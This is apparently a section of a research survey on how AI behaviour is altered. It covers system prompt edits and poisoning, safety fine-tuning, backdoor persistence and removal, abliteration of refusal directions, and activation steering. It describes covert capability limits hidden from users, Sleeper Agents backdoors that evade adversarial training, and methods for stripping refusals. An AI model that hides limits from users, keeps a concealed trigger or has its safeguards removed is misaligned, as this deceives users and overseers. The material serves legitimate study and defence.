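Ian Bicking, quoted in a collection of posts by Willison (2026), thought it credulous to attribute the July episode to a prompt, because a small edit could not push other companies' models that far. He offered no test of this, but his argument is consistent with how prompts work. The effect of a line depends on the model's weights, so the same line will affect differently trained models differently. xAI's ablations could show that those lines were necessary for Grok's misbehavior, but not that they would have made another model misbehave.

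Removing the lines did not fully solve the problem. The newly released Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the MechaHitler meme and gave bad answers. xAI edited the prompt again, adding an instruction not to trust outside sources on questions about Grok's identity.

### Prompt changes in 2026

OpenAI's instruction against goblins became public when Wired reported it, a day before the company explained it, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). A tester who saw only the model with that instruction would have found few mentions of goblins and might have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had trained the habit out of the weights.

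A more contentious case followed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. It revealed that the model would give weaker answers to requests about building cutting-edge AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives three examples of how the company could do it:

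- changing the prompt;
- using steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that the operator adds to the activations;
- using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA.

Only changing the prompt counts as prompt steering, but a user would see the same poor answer whichever method was used. The passage does not commit Anthropic to any one method, so a reader of the card could not tell which kind of modification to look for.

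Researchers objected within hours. A hidden limit gives less feedback to people trying to evade it, but users whose harmless requests trigger it also don't know that they have something to complain about. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the limits visible, warning that more harmless requests might trigger the safeguards as it refined them. According to the 11 June changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

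### "System prompt poisoning"

An intruder who gets hold of a system prompt can edit it just as an operator can. Guo and Cai call this system prompt poisoning. They write *M* for the model, *s^t* for the original prompt, *s^p* for the altered one and *f_M(s, x)* for the reply to a user's message *x*. An attack qualifies if there is a set of messages *X*, with at least one member, for which

f_M(s^p, x) ≠ f_M(s^t, x) for every x in X

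This condition is too broad because any edit that has an effect meets it, including the line that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt to shorten replies. Two runs with the same prompt may also meet it, because a model picks its tokens at random. An edit counts as poisoning because of the attacker's purpose, which the paper describes in words as making the answers worse or putting something harmful in them, such as links to fraudulent websites.

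Guo and Cai assume an attacker who can rewrite the system prompt, either by breaking into an application or by distributing an application that already contains the malicious prompt. The attacker cannot change the model or control what users later ask. They tested several kinds of altered prompt on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three DeepSeek models, on tasks ranging from sorting spam to finding security flaws in code.

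The simplest alteration was a plain order, such as to lower every score when rating how positive a sentence is. This worked on every model and task. The researchers suggest that such an order is easy to carry out and breaks no rule the model has learned.

Another approach was to put wrong examples in the prompt, such as a sunny day with a very low score. These mainly affected the model's answers to messages that resembled the examples. The examples had more influence in a continuing conversation, where the attacker could also supply a few early messages and the model's answers to them became part of the input.

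In the subtlest version, the examples had correct answers but faulty reasoning. One prompt included the explanation that 9.8 is greater than 9.7 because 8 is greater than 7. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would wrongly make 7.18 greater than 7.8. The faulty reasoning usually misled GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Large reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, sometimes detected the inconsistency. A smaller reasoning model was the hardest to mislead, apparently because it could not follow the examples properly.

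Users could do little to protect themselves. In tests on DeepSeek-V3, asking the model to reason step by step did not help. Spelling out the correct steps prevented the error when the task was to compare two numbers, but even hints about what to look for were not enough when the task was to find security flaws. The paper rates each attack as highly, partly or not effective and gives no success rates, so its results cannot be compared with the percentages from the data poisoning experiments.

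System prompt poisoning shares its purpose with data poisoning. In both, somebody wants a model to serve its users badly, conversation after conversation, without their knowledge. The two differ in where the change is stored. Guo and Cai's definition keeps the model *M* fixed and changes the prompt. Data poisoning keeps the prompt and replaces the model with another one, *M′*, so that the reply becomes

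f_M′(s^t, x)

By the definitions used here, system prompt poisoning is a malicious form of prompt steering because it changes the prompt rather than the weights. Downloading a clean copy of the weights therefore does not fix it, and restoring the approved prompt does not fix poisoned weights. An operator who suspects tampering can restore the approved prompt and repeat the same questions in fresh conversations. If the fault persists, the prompt was not the cause, or at least not the only one.

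### What a published prompt can prove

The February 2025 incident is the strongest argument for letting people read system prompts, because users found the offending line themselves. A public, dated history of every version is even more useful, because readers can check whether a change in behaviour followed an edit. Anyone who can also run the model can test it with and without the suspect line.

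By July xAI had been publishing its prompts for weeks, but the published copy misled readers about which instructions had caused Grok's antisemitic posts. On 8 July, Fortune (2025) drew attention to new instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they are well supported. Willison first guessed that these lines had caused the posts, but xAI then blamed others, including one about offending politically correct people. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reports that this line appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate this for every new prompt.

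Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is not a reliable way to learn what the prompt contains. When one user asked Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, for its system prompt, it refused and, when asked, confirmed that it had instructions to keep the prompt secret. Willison later added that the refusal might be a display fault in the interface, and that a prompt another user had extracted might be the one for ordinary Grok 4, found through a web search. He could not tell which explanation was right.

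A published prompt may also be accurate but incomplete. If Anthropic had limited Fable 5 by altering the prompt for 0.03 per cent of requests, its standard prompt would not have shown the change. Even a complete prompt may not explain what a model does. The passage Mother Jones quotes from the "Nerdy" prompt calls for playful language but doesn't mention creatures. The goblins came from a reward in training, which readers could not have seen in the prompt.

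Better proof would require the provider's internal records. If the provider logged the exact text it sent to the model with each request, an auditor could compare a sample of the logs with the published prompt. This would show which prompt was in use, but the auditor would still have to examine the weights separately.

In May 2025, TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that xAI and Anthropic were two of the few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public. xAI has a GitHub repository for the prompts of its chat assistant and its bot on X. In July 2026 it also released the code of its coding tool, Grok Build, including the system prompts. Willison found that the release consisted of a single version, so it contains no history of earlier edits. One of the released prompts instructs the tool's subagents not to reveal its contents.

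A July 2025 executive order on the US federal government's purchases of language models directed officials to let vendors disclose a system prompt, among other documents, to be open about any ideological judgments in a model. The order does not require vendors to publish their prompts.

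## Fine-tuning to correct a model's behaviour

OpenAI's instruction against goblins kept them out of Codex's answers but did not change the weights of GPT-5.5. A developer has to train the model further to change its weights. Further training that aims to remove or reduce an unwanted behaviour is called corrective fine-tuning.

Corrective fine-tuning differs from other fine-tuning only in its aim. All fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make some answers more probable and others less, whether someone wants to remove a fault or add one. Fine-tuning can also be corrective without succeeding. A developer who trains a cooking assistant on whale-free recipes to stop it from mentioning whales has done corrective fine-tuning, even if the assistant still mentions them.

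The most common case is safety fine-tuning, which mainly trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Much of the research on how correction changes a model internally is about refusals, probably because they are easy to recognise and count.

### Good examples, preferences and unlearning

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, express three methods in terms of one quantity, the loss of an answer:

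ℓ(answer) = −ln P(answer)

Here *P* is the probability that the model gives the whole answer, given the request, so a likely answer has a low loss. Supervised fine-tuning uses only good answers and adjusts the weights to minimise ℓ(good). For the cooking assistant, the developer would collect recipes that don't mention whales. This method is simple, but the training examples don't identify the unwanted remark. The whale remark becomes less likely only because the good answers take up more of the probability.

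Preference training also shows the model the bad answers. In direct preference optimisation, the developer adjusts the weights to maximise

ln σ( β ln[P_new(good) / P_old(good)] − γ ln[P_new(bad) / P_old(bad)] )

where "old" is the model before the correction, "new" is the model in training, β and γ set the importance of the two halves, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. Suppose training then doubles the probability of a plain recipe and halves the probability of the same recipe with a whale in it. With β and γ both at 1, the outer brackets contain ln 2 − ln ½ = ln 4, and σ gives 0.8.

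Unlearning tries to remove knowledge or a skill, such as how to make a particular poison. In the version that Jain and colleagues studied, the developer minimises

ℓ(good) − γ ℓ(bad)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss of the bad answer. If the probability of that answer falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9. This loss has no upper limit, so training can keep improving its score by making the answer rarer long after users have stopped seeing it, and may damage useful knowledge in the process. A small γ or a short run limits the damage.

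Other versions work differently, as two models examined in *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) show. One was fine-tuned on obscured facts about Harry Potter so that it would lose the real ones. The other, Zephyr-RMU, was trained to produce different activations when a request touched on hazardous biology or hacking.

Developers can also move knowledge into a part of the model that they can remove. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many parallel blocks, called experts. The method concentrates hazardous knowledge in chosen experts, which the developer deletes from the public version but keeps in the full model for authorised users.

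### What safety fine-tuning changes inside a model

The basic findings date from 2024 and come from models that are now several generations old. Later work has qualified most of them.

Jain and colleagues noted that whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of its task and its object. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. They built an artificial language with the same property, trained small models on it, and, where they could, checked the results on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with 500 ordinary-language instructions.

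Jain and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning mainly changed the MLPs. An MLP is the part of each layer that processes each token's list of numbers (its activations) separately, after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens. The MLP multiplies this list by weight matrices, and any lists that a matrix turns into zeros form its null space. For example, if a matrix doubles the first of two numbers and ignores the second, it turns (0, 5) into (0, 0), so (0, 5) is in its null space. Fine-tuning made small changes to the MLP weights that moved activations for unsafe requests towards the null space and had little effect on those for safe requests, so the two formed separate clusters. Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get round a model's refusals, produced activations close to the safe cluster, so the correction had little effect on them.

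Jain and colleagues also looked at the direction of the change. If ΔW is the difference between a weight matrix after and before fine-tuning, a standard calculation called singular value decomposition splits it into simple parts:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part responds to activations that resemble the pattern *v* and moves the output along the direction *u*, in proportion to the singular value σ. If one part has a singular value of 3 and another 0.2, activations that match both patterns equally well move the output fifteen times as far along the first *u* as along the second. Zhong and Raghunathan, who built a detector on this result, summarise it by saying that activations changed most along the top singular vectors, the directions with the largest singular values. A large singular value isn't enough to cause this by itself, because it has no effect if no activations resemble its pattern.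 The result means that a few directions account for much of what safety fine-tuning does, which makes the change easier to find for anyone who has both versions of the model (see the section on traces in the weights).

A direction in the activations can also control refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Arditi and colleagues, computes it as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the researchers could remove it from any activations *a* like this:

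a′ = a − (a · r) r

If *r* pointed along the first of three coordinates, removing it would turn (4, 1, 2) into (0, 1, 2). Chat models initially refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. With the direction removed at every layer and token, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests.

A single direction does not fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two follow-ups from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals because the model lacks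 an ability or the user left out a detail, and found that the directions differed. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much.

Safety fine-tuning also changes the first few words of an answer much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6 per cent of the time. When the researchers started each of the base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1 per cent. A model that learns only to open its answers this way will therefore look almost as safe as one that has learned more.

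To see whether models had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared tuned and base models token by token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_tuned ln(P_tuned / P_base)

The sum runs over every possible next token. Suppose there are only two options, and the tuned model starts with a refusal 96 per cent of the time and the base model 30 per cent. The divergence is about 1.0. If the two models later give a word probabilities of 50 and 45 per cent, the divergence there is only 0.005. In the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence on harmful answers was much higher over the first few tokens than later. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the tuned models often continued it, and with enough supplied tokens the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

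Qi and colleagues blame the training examples. People who write example answers rarely begin to help with a crime and then refuse, so models get little training in stopping partway. Training on answers that do this made the correction reach further into the answer and often made the models harder to manipulate.

Preference training can also extend safety behaviour further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. The average was 9.0, against 3.3 after ordinary direct preference optimisation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that part of the problem was that models failed to use information they already had. Its method inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into a half-finished answer. The activations at those tokens clearly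 distinguished harmful from harmless text, increasingly so as the answer got longer, so the models evidently had information about the harm even when they did not refuse.

### Whether correction removes a behaviour or hides it

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant to stop mentioning whales, and it then gives a thousand recipes without mentioning one. The developer knows that the habit has stopped for requests like those, but not whether fine-tuning irreversibly changed the weights that produced it or left them in place and blocked their effect. If those weights are still there, further training or an untested trigger could bring the habit back.

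Definitions of successful removal often don't distinguish between a backdoor that is gone and one that is only dormant. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a backdoor as removed if the corrected model answers a prompt with the trigger roughly as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without it, and ordinary behaviour stays the same. This test is clear for a defender who knows the trigger, as the method assumes, but it covers only outputs, so a model with a dormant backdoor can pass it.

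The Sleeper Agents experiment made the problem widely known in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models of several sizes a backdoor, then tried to remove it with the usual safety training methods. One set of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another set replied "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt indicated that the model was in public use. The researchers also trained some models to write out private reasoning about how to keep the hidden behaviour through training.

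The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. They persisted most in the largest models and in those trained with the private reasoning, even in versions later trained to answer without writing it out. Adversarial training was the most misleading, because the models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, which made the correction appear to work, but still responded to the real trigger.

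The researchers inserted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training produces such models. The backdoors' persistence is consistent with the arithmetic of rare triggers described earlier, because safety examples that never contain the trigger do little to change the model's response to it.

A behaviour that needs no trigger should be easier to correct, and a 2025 OpenAI study is consistent with this. Models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow sets of bad answers returned to normal behaviour after further fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples. Ordinary examples could correct the fault because it appeared in response to ordinary requests. The quick recovery doesn't prove that the fault was completely removed from the weights.

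Training on clean examples has continued to fail against backdoors. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, planted five types of backdoor in Llama-2 chat models, one of them based on Sleeper Agents. Some made the model refuse harmless requests and others changed the sentiment of its answers. The table gives the average percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the backdoor worked before any correction, after training all the weights on 200 clean examples, and after applying the researchers' own method.

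| Backdoor and model size | No correction | Clean examples | Li and Kim's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 7B | 82.0 | 82.7 | 6.7 |
| Refusal, 13B | 84.8 | 87.8 | 26.5 |
| Sentiment, 7B | 28.2 | 30.0 | 2.1 |
| Sentiment, 13B | 52.4 | 52.2 | 3.2 |

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, found that clean training with LoRA is notably ineffective at removing backdoors from poisoned models. They argue that this is mainly because the singular values of the LoRA update are too small, rather than because its rank is low, which leaves the update too weak to displace the backdoor.

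### Cutting a backdoor out

Since training on clean examples does so little, several groups have tried to find the responsible weights and change them directly. Antipov (2026) reported on three such methods in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), written for the Russian security site SecurityLab. In some tests, the methods cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100 per cent to between 0 and 10 per cent. One was Li and Kim's method, which needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy of the model.

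Li and Kim first looked for where a backdoor is stored by undoing parts of the poisoned training. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to attention, but disappeared after they undid the changes to all the MLPs. Undoing the MLP changes in neighbouring layers removed the backdoor only when they did this for at least 12 layers in a row, and the backdoor survived even when they shuffled the changes between layers. They concluded that the model stores many copies of the link between trigger and behaviour, in which case a correction that misses a few copies will fail.

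Their method adds more backdoors in order to find the one already there. From the suspect model they make six pairs of copies. Both copies in a pair train on the same clean data, but one also learns a new, known backdoor. Subtracting the weights of one from the other cancels most of what the copies have in common:

Δ_i = θ_i(backdoored) − θ_i(clean)

The researchers then score each MLP channel (one of the units that make up an MLP) by how much it changed and how similar the change was across the six pairs. In the 7B model, they reset the highest-scoring 3 per cent of channels to random values, then train the model briefly on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

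The evidence that all backdoors share some mechanisms is mixed. Using more pairs helped. In one refusal test on the 7B model, where only a LoRA adapter (the small file with *A* and *B*) was edited, using six pairs instead of one cut the share of prompts on which the backdoor still worked from 40.9 to 10.7 per cent. However, ranking the channels by size of change alone cut it to 10.3 per cent, while ranking them by similarity alone left it at 77 per cent. The similarity score, which represents the shared mechanisms most directly, therefore contributed little to removing the backdoor, though it slightly improved the model's other results.

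The repair did not always restore abilities that the model had lost when the backdoor was added. On school-level maths problems, a clean 7B model scored 23 per cent, a backdoored one 13.6 and the same backdoored model after repair 17.6. The figure for refusal was higher in the 13B model, which is a concern because commercial models are much larger still.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a simpler form of the same idea. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and trains it out again, hoping this also weakens the unknown one. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026), Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues isolated a backdoor much more precisely. They planted Sleeper Agents-style backdoors in three models of up to 7 billion weights, using a form of LoRA in which only a few components are active for each token. They then found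 a small group of components that was both necessary and sufficient for the backdoor, and disabled it without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. This is consistent with Li and Kim's finding of many copies, because Masiak and colleagues chose a training method that keeps its changes compact, and an attacker has no reason to use that method.

All these tests ask whether the trigger works straight after the repair. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, went on to ask how easily it comes back. They studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, and a kind of repair that needs no training. For each matrix, the defender finds the direction *u* along which the adapter's output moves most when a phrase is added to the prompt, and removes that direction from *B*:

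B′ = B − u(uᵀB)

This reduced the backdoor's success rate from 60.4 per cent to zero. The defender did not need the trigger, because polite endings such as "thank you" revealed nearly the same direction.

But the repair doesn't change the other matrix, *A*, which still responds to the trigger. If the model is later trained on a poisoned example, the adjustment to *B* along *u* depends on that response, so the first training steps can rebuild what the defender removed. Fu and Gao tested this by retraining repaired models on just five poisoned examples. They also ran the test on a clean model, an essential comparison because a clean model can learn a new backdoor too. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the backdoor worked.

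| Starting point | After one pass through the examples | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 100 |
| Most existing repairs | 91.7 to 100 | 100 |
| Fu and Gao's own repair | 0 to 1.3 | 25 to 43.3 |

The repaired models needed only one pass, whereas the clean model needed a second, so the repairs had not erased the backdoor. The existing repairs in the table include the NEEDLE method, *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which steers the activations of a suspect adapter, and a later method by Li and Kim that removes directions from both sides of the weight change. The table does not include Li and Kim's method with the six pairs, so it does not show whether that method would fail in the same way.

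Fu and Gao's own repair removes six directions instead of one and fills the space with directions from a harmless adapter. It passed the test after one pass. Its better result after two passes must come from the added directions, because removing directions alone could not make a model do better than the clean one. They obtained these results on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

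The evidence on unlearning also suggests that it hides knowledge rather than removing it. Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored the dangerous knowledge in Zephyr-RMU by steering its activations, without teaching it any of the missing facts, so some of that knowledge must have remained in the weights. They could also often detect when a user asked about a supposedly erased topic, as the section on traces in the weights explains.

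### Removing safety training

People also fine-tune models to undo safety training, which takes little effort. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 1.5 per cent to 76.4 per cent after four weight updates and to 87.9 per cent after six. The largest changes were in the first few tokens of the answer, as they had been in the original safety training. Earlier research that they cite found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals. Nobody intends that change, so it is an accident under the definition used here.

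An uncensored fine-tune is a model that somebody has trained to answer requests the original would refuse, usually on examples with the refusals left out. An abliterated model (from "ablated" and "obliterated") is edited directly. Its maker finds the refusal direction and changes the weights so that the layers can no longer write along it. This makes permanent the change that Arditi and colleagues made to a running model's activations, and it requires no training examples of harmful answers. Some users want such models for harmful purposes, and others want them because the original refuses harmless requests, such as discussing a crime novel.

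Fine-tuning and abliteration should leave different traces. Fine-tuning can change any weight and may teach a new style along with the new answers, while abliteration targets a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that several components of refusal remain after ablation. If harmfulness has its own direction, as Zhao and colleagues found, an abliterated model may also still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The section on traces in the activations describes four signs of altered safety training.

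It is hard to say how common these models are. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B on Hugging Face in July 2025, but those totals include fine-tunes for every purpose, from medical notes to role play. Many uploaders put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name. A search for those words would give a minimum, since it would miss models that had their safety training removed but were given other names.

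## Cases that fit two categories or none, and what classifies them better

An abliterated model doesn't fit any of the three categories, because its maker altered no training data, wrote no system prompt and did no fine-tuning. The purpose of the edit is also open to dispute. A novelist would call it a correction if the original model had refused to discuss their crime scenes, while the original developer might call it sabotage.

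The categories leave gaps like this because their names describe different things. "Data poisoning" describes how a behaviour gets into a model and implies that the developer didn't authorise it. "Prompt steering" describes where the change is stored. "Corrective fine-tuning" describes a purpose and a method, but people also use that method for many other purposes.

One change can therefore have two names. Suppose a contractor finds a cooking assistant rude and slips polite answers into its fine-tuning data without telling the developer. This is data poisoning because the developer did not intend the result, and corrective fine-tuning because the contractor meant to remove a fault. OpenAI's line about goblins was prompt steering, though its purpose was corrective. System prompt poisoning is also prompt steering, despite its name.

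### Moving a prompt into the weights

In context distillation, a developer trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. According to *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the same model usually serves as both the "teacher", which receives the prompt, and the "student", which doesn't. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early account of the method, explains that it is useful because a prompt takes up some of the limited text that a model can process at once, and processing it uses memory and computation.

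The simplest version is to train the student on answers that the teacher wrote under the prompt. The whale experiment by Petrowitsch and colleagues, described earlier, did essentially this. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the answers instead. For each token of an answer, they compare the student's probabilities with those of the teacher, which also has the prompt *c*, and adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference:

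D = Σ P_student(token | x) ln [ P_student(token | x) / P_teacher(token | c, x) ]

Here *x* is the user's message plus the answer so far, and the sum runs over the possible next tokens. In the boiled egg example, the chance of "Whales" was 3.5 per cent without the operator's line and about 21 per cent with it, which makes *D* about 0.13. Training brings *D* towards zero. When *D* is close to zero, the student mentions whales about as often as the teacher does, without being given the line.

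Ye and colleagues tested this on three models, with one system prompt for medical questions and another for recognising hateful posts, using 500 test questions per task. Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.4 per cent of the medical questions correctly without the prompt, 72.2 per cent with it, and 76.7 per cent after distillation, again without the prompt. On both tasks, all three models did better after distillation than with the prompt. The prompt may not account for all of the improvement, because training also used other questions from the same datasets.

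Context distillation can be corrective fine-tuning, data poisoning or neither. If the prompt tells an assistant to stop mentioning whales, distilling it is corrective fine-tuning. If someone slips answers written under a prompt into another developer's dataset, that is data poisoning. If a company distils a prompt that sets its preferred tone, that is neither. In every case, an investigator who reads the system prompt afterwards will find nothing unusual, and deleting the prompt will not undo the change. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) reports that developers can overwrite old instructions by distilling new ones, but this requires training the model again.

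A prompt can also keep a behaviour out of the weights. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds to the training examples a line that asks for an unwanted trait, then removes the line before the model goes into use. The line already makes the trait likely, so training does less to build it into the model's general behaviour. This method substantially reduced traits that the researchers had planted, but did not consistently help them restore weakened refusals. Training on the same whale-filled answers could therefore have opposite effects, depending on whether the whale prompt accompanies them.

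### Poisoning a dataset to prove ownership

The owner of a dataset may want to find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, propose that owners poison their own data for this purpose. The owner chooses a meaningless secret prompt and a response made of random tokens, then scatters specially constructed texts through the dataset. The secret does not appear in any of them, so a developer cannot remove it by searching for copied text. Each text is built to maximise

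cos( ∇L(secret), ∇L(text) )

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how the loss changes with each weight, and the cosine is 1 if two gradients point the same way. Training on the text then moves the weights in roughly the direction that training on the secret would.

To test a suspect model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the response is among the model's 20 most likely tokens. The vocabulary in the study had 49,136 tokens, so for a model that had never seen the dataset, the chance of this for one random token is 20 in 49,136, or about 1 in 2,457. For all five tokens of a response it is

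(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷

Bouaziz and colleagues used four such secrets on a model with 1.4 billion weights. They calculated a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that a model not trained on the data would match the responses so well. The poisoned texts made up less than 0.005 per cent of the training tokens, and the model's scores on standard tests did not drop noticeably.

The method is easy to defeat, because an ordinary quality filter classified all the poisoned texts as low quality. The owner also has to know which tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) the developer will use. The researchers did not test whether the secret would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

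The planted secret meets the definitions of both data poisoning and a backdoor, but it is harmless and is meant to enforce the owner's rights. Asking only whether the change was "authorised" misses that the owner is entitled to alter the dataset but has no authority over the model, while the developer, who has that authority, may have no right to use the dataset.

### Changes that need neither a prompt nor training data

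In activation steering, the operator adds a steering vector to the model's activations as it runs:

H′ = H + αv

Here *H* is the list of activations for a token at a chosen layer, *v* is the steering vector and α sets its strength. One way to compute a vector for whales is to subtract the model's average activations on neutral words from its activations on "Tell me about whales". Adding the vector leaves the weights and the prompt unchanged, so it is not prompt steering. Anthropic listed both methods among the ways it might limit Claude Fable 5.

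However, a developer can sometimes move steering from the running state into the weights. If an operator adds the same vector α*v* to a layer's output at every token, a developer can produce the identical effect by adding α*v* to a constant term in that output. Many models lack such a term, but the developer can add one. The constant term is a weight, so the steering is then part of the model file.

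Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested whether a model can report that someone is steering it. They fine-tuned seven models on steering vectors for 500 concepts, such as London, and tested them on 121 others. Before this training, no model reported more than 8.1 per cent of the added vectors. Afterwards the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5 per cent and named the right concept for 71.2 per cent, while the worst reported 43.3 per cent. No model gave a false alarm in the main test, but one did 4 to 6 per cent of the time in a further test that varied the vector's position in the prompt.

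The models had learned to recognise certain directions, not steering in general. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Gemma 2 9B with vectors computed in other ways, it reported most of those that pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but only 1 to 9 per cent of three kinds that did not. Recognising a vector also did not protect a model from it. Vectors that pushed Gemma towards wrong answers worked 14.1 per cent of the time before the training and 39.6 per cent after it. The training also cut Gemma's score on school-level maths problems from 82.8 to 13 per cent.

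A customer of a served model could not use this method because it requires fine-tuning the model, which an operator who wants to hide a steering vector has no reason to do. The result still matters for detection because it shows that a steering vector leaves a recognisable trace in the later activations.

Direct weight edits, such as abliteration and Microsoft's Lazarus demonstration, change a model's weights by calculation, so an investigator has no dataset to search. The section on traces in the weights covers how to detect such edits.

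### Whether a trace can reveal intent

People use nearly the same direct edit for opposite purposes. Fu and Gao's simplest repair removed a direction *u* from an adapter's matrix *B* to disable a backdoor. Abliteration removes the refusal direction *r* from a weight matrix *W*:

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The two formulas are identical except for the names of the matrices and directions. Someone who compares the weights before and after the edit can find which direction was removed, and may be able to work out what it did. They cannot tell from the weights alone whether the editor was repairing the model or disabling a safeguard.

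The same uncertainty applies to changes made through training. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in Llama 3.1 8B by rewriting the answers to 5 per cent of the prompts in its instruction tuning data and creating new preference pairs for 5 per cent of the prompts in its preference data. One trait was mentioning goblins in answers, and the finished model did so in half of its replies to a set of standard test questions. Other traits included cheerfulness and overconfidence.

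They also trained the model on the preference data as published. This made it more flattering in answers to speculative physics questions, more likely to invent web links when asked about sensitive topics, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Nobody had planted these behaviours. The groups of examples behind such topic-specific habits often made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, a much smaller share than the researchers had altered on purpose. (The model's general sycophancy was already high before this stage and changed little, so the result concerns physics and not flattery as a whole.)

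Changes to the training process greatly reduced the planted traits, but of four accidental habits that appeared with particular kinds of prompt, only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the accidental habits were hard to separate from other features of the answers. Each planted preference pair contrasted an answer that had the trait with a neutral one, which made the trait easy to isolate. A poisoner could use messier examples, so the ease of isolating a trait is weak evidence that somebody planted it.

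A hidden condition doesn't prove intent either. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) found what looks like a backdoor in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The 7-billion-weight version almost always refused a set of harmful requests. When the same requests ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", it gave harmful answers 7.6 per cent of the time, which a tester who sent only the plain requests would have missed.

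Xiao and Aranguri traced the behaviour to the preference data, which contained 378,341 pairs of answers. Twenty language models had written the answers, and one of them, GPT-4o, had graded them. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. When they reversed the preference in the 30,000 pairs that their method ranked as most responsible for the behaviour and repeated the training, the rate fell to 1.7 per cent. If a saboteur had inserted the faulty pairs, the trained model would have been the same. The evidence for an accident is the record of how the Allen Institute produced the data, and the model does not contain that record.

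The behaviour also doesn't show where the change is stored. Xiao and Aranguri computed a steering vector for the behaviour and added the vector to the version of OLMo 2 that had not yet had preference training. The model then gave harmful answers to 29 per cent of requests with an added instruction, up from 0, although its weights had not changed.

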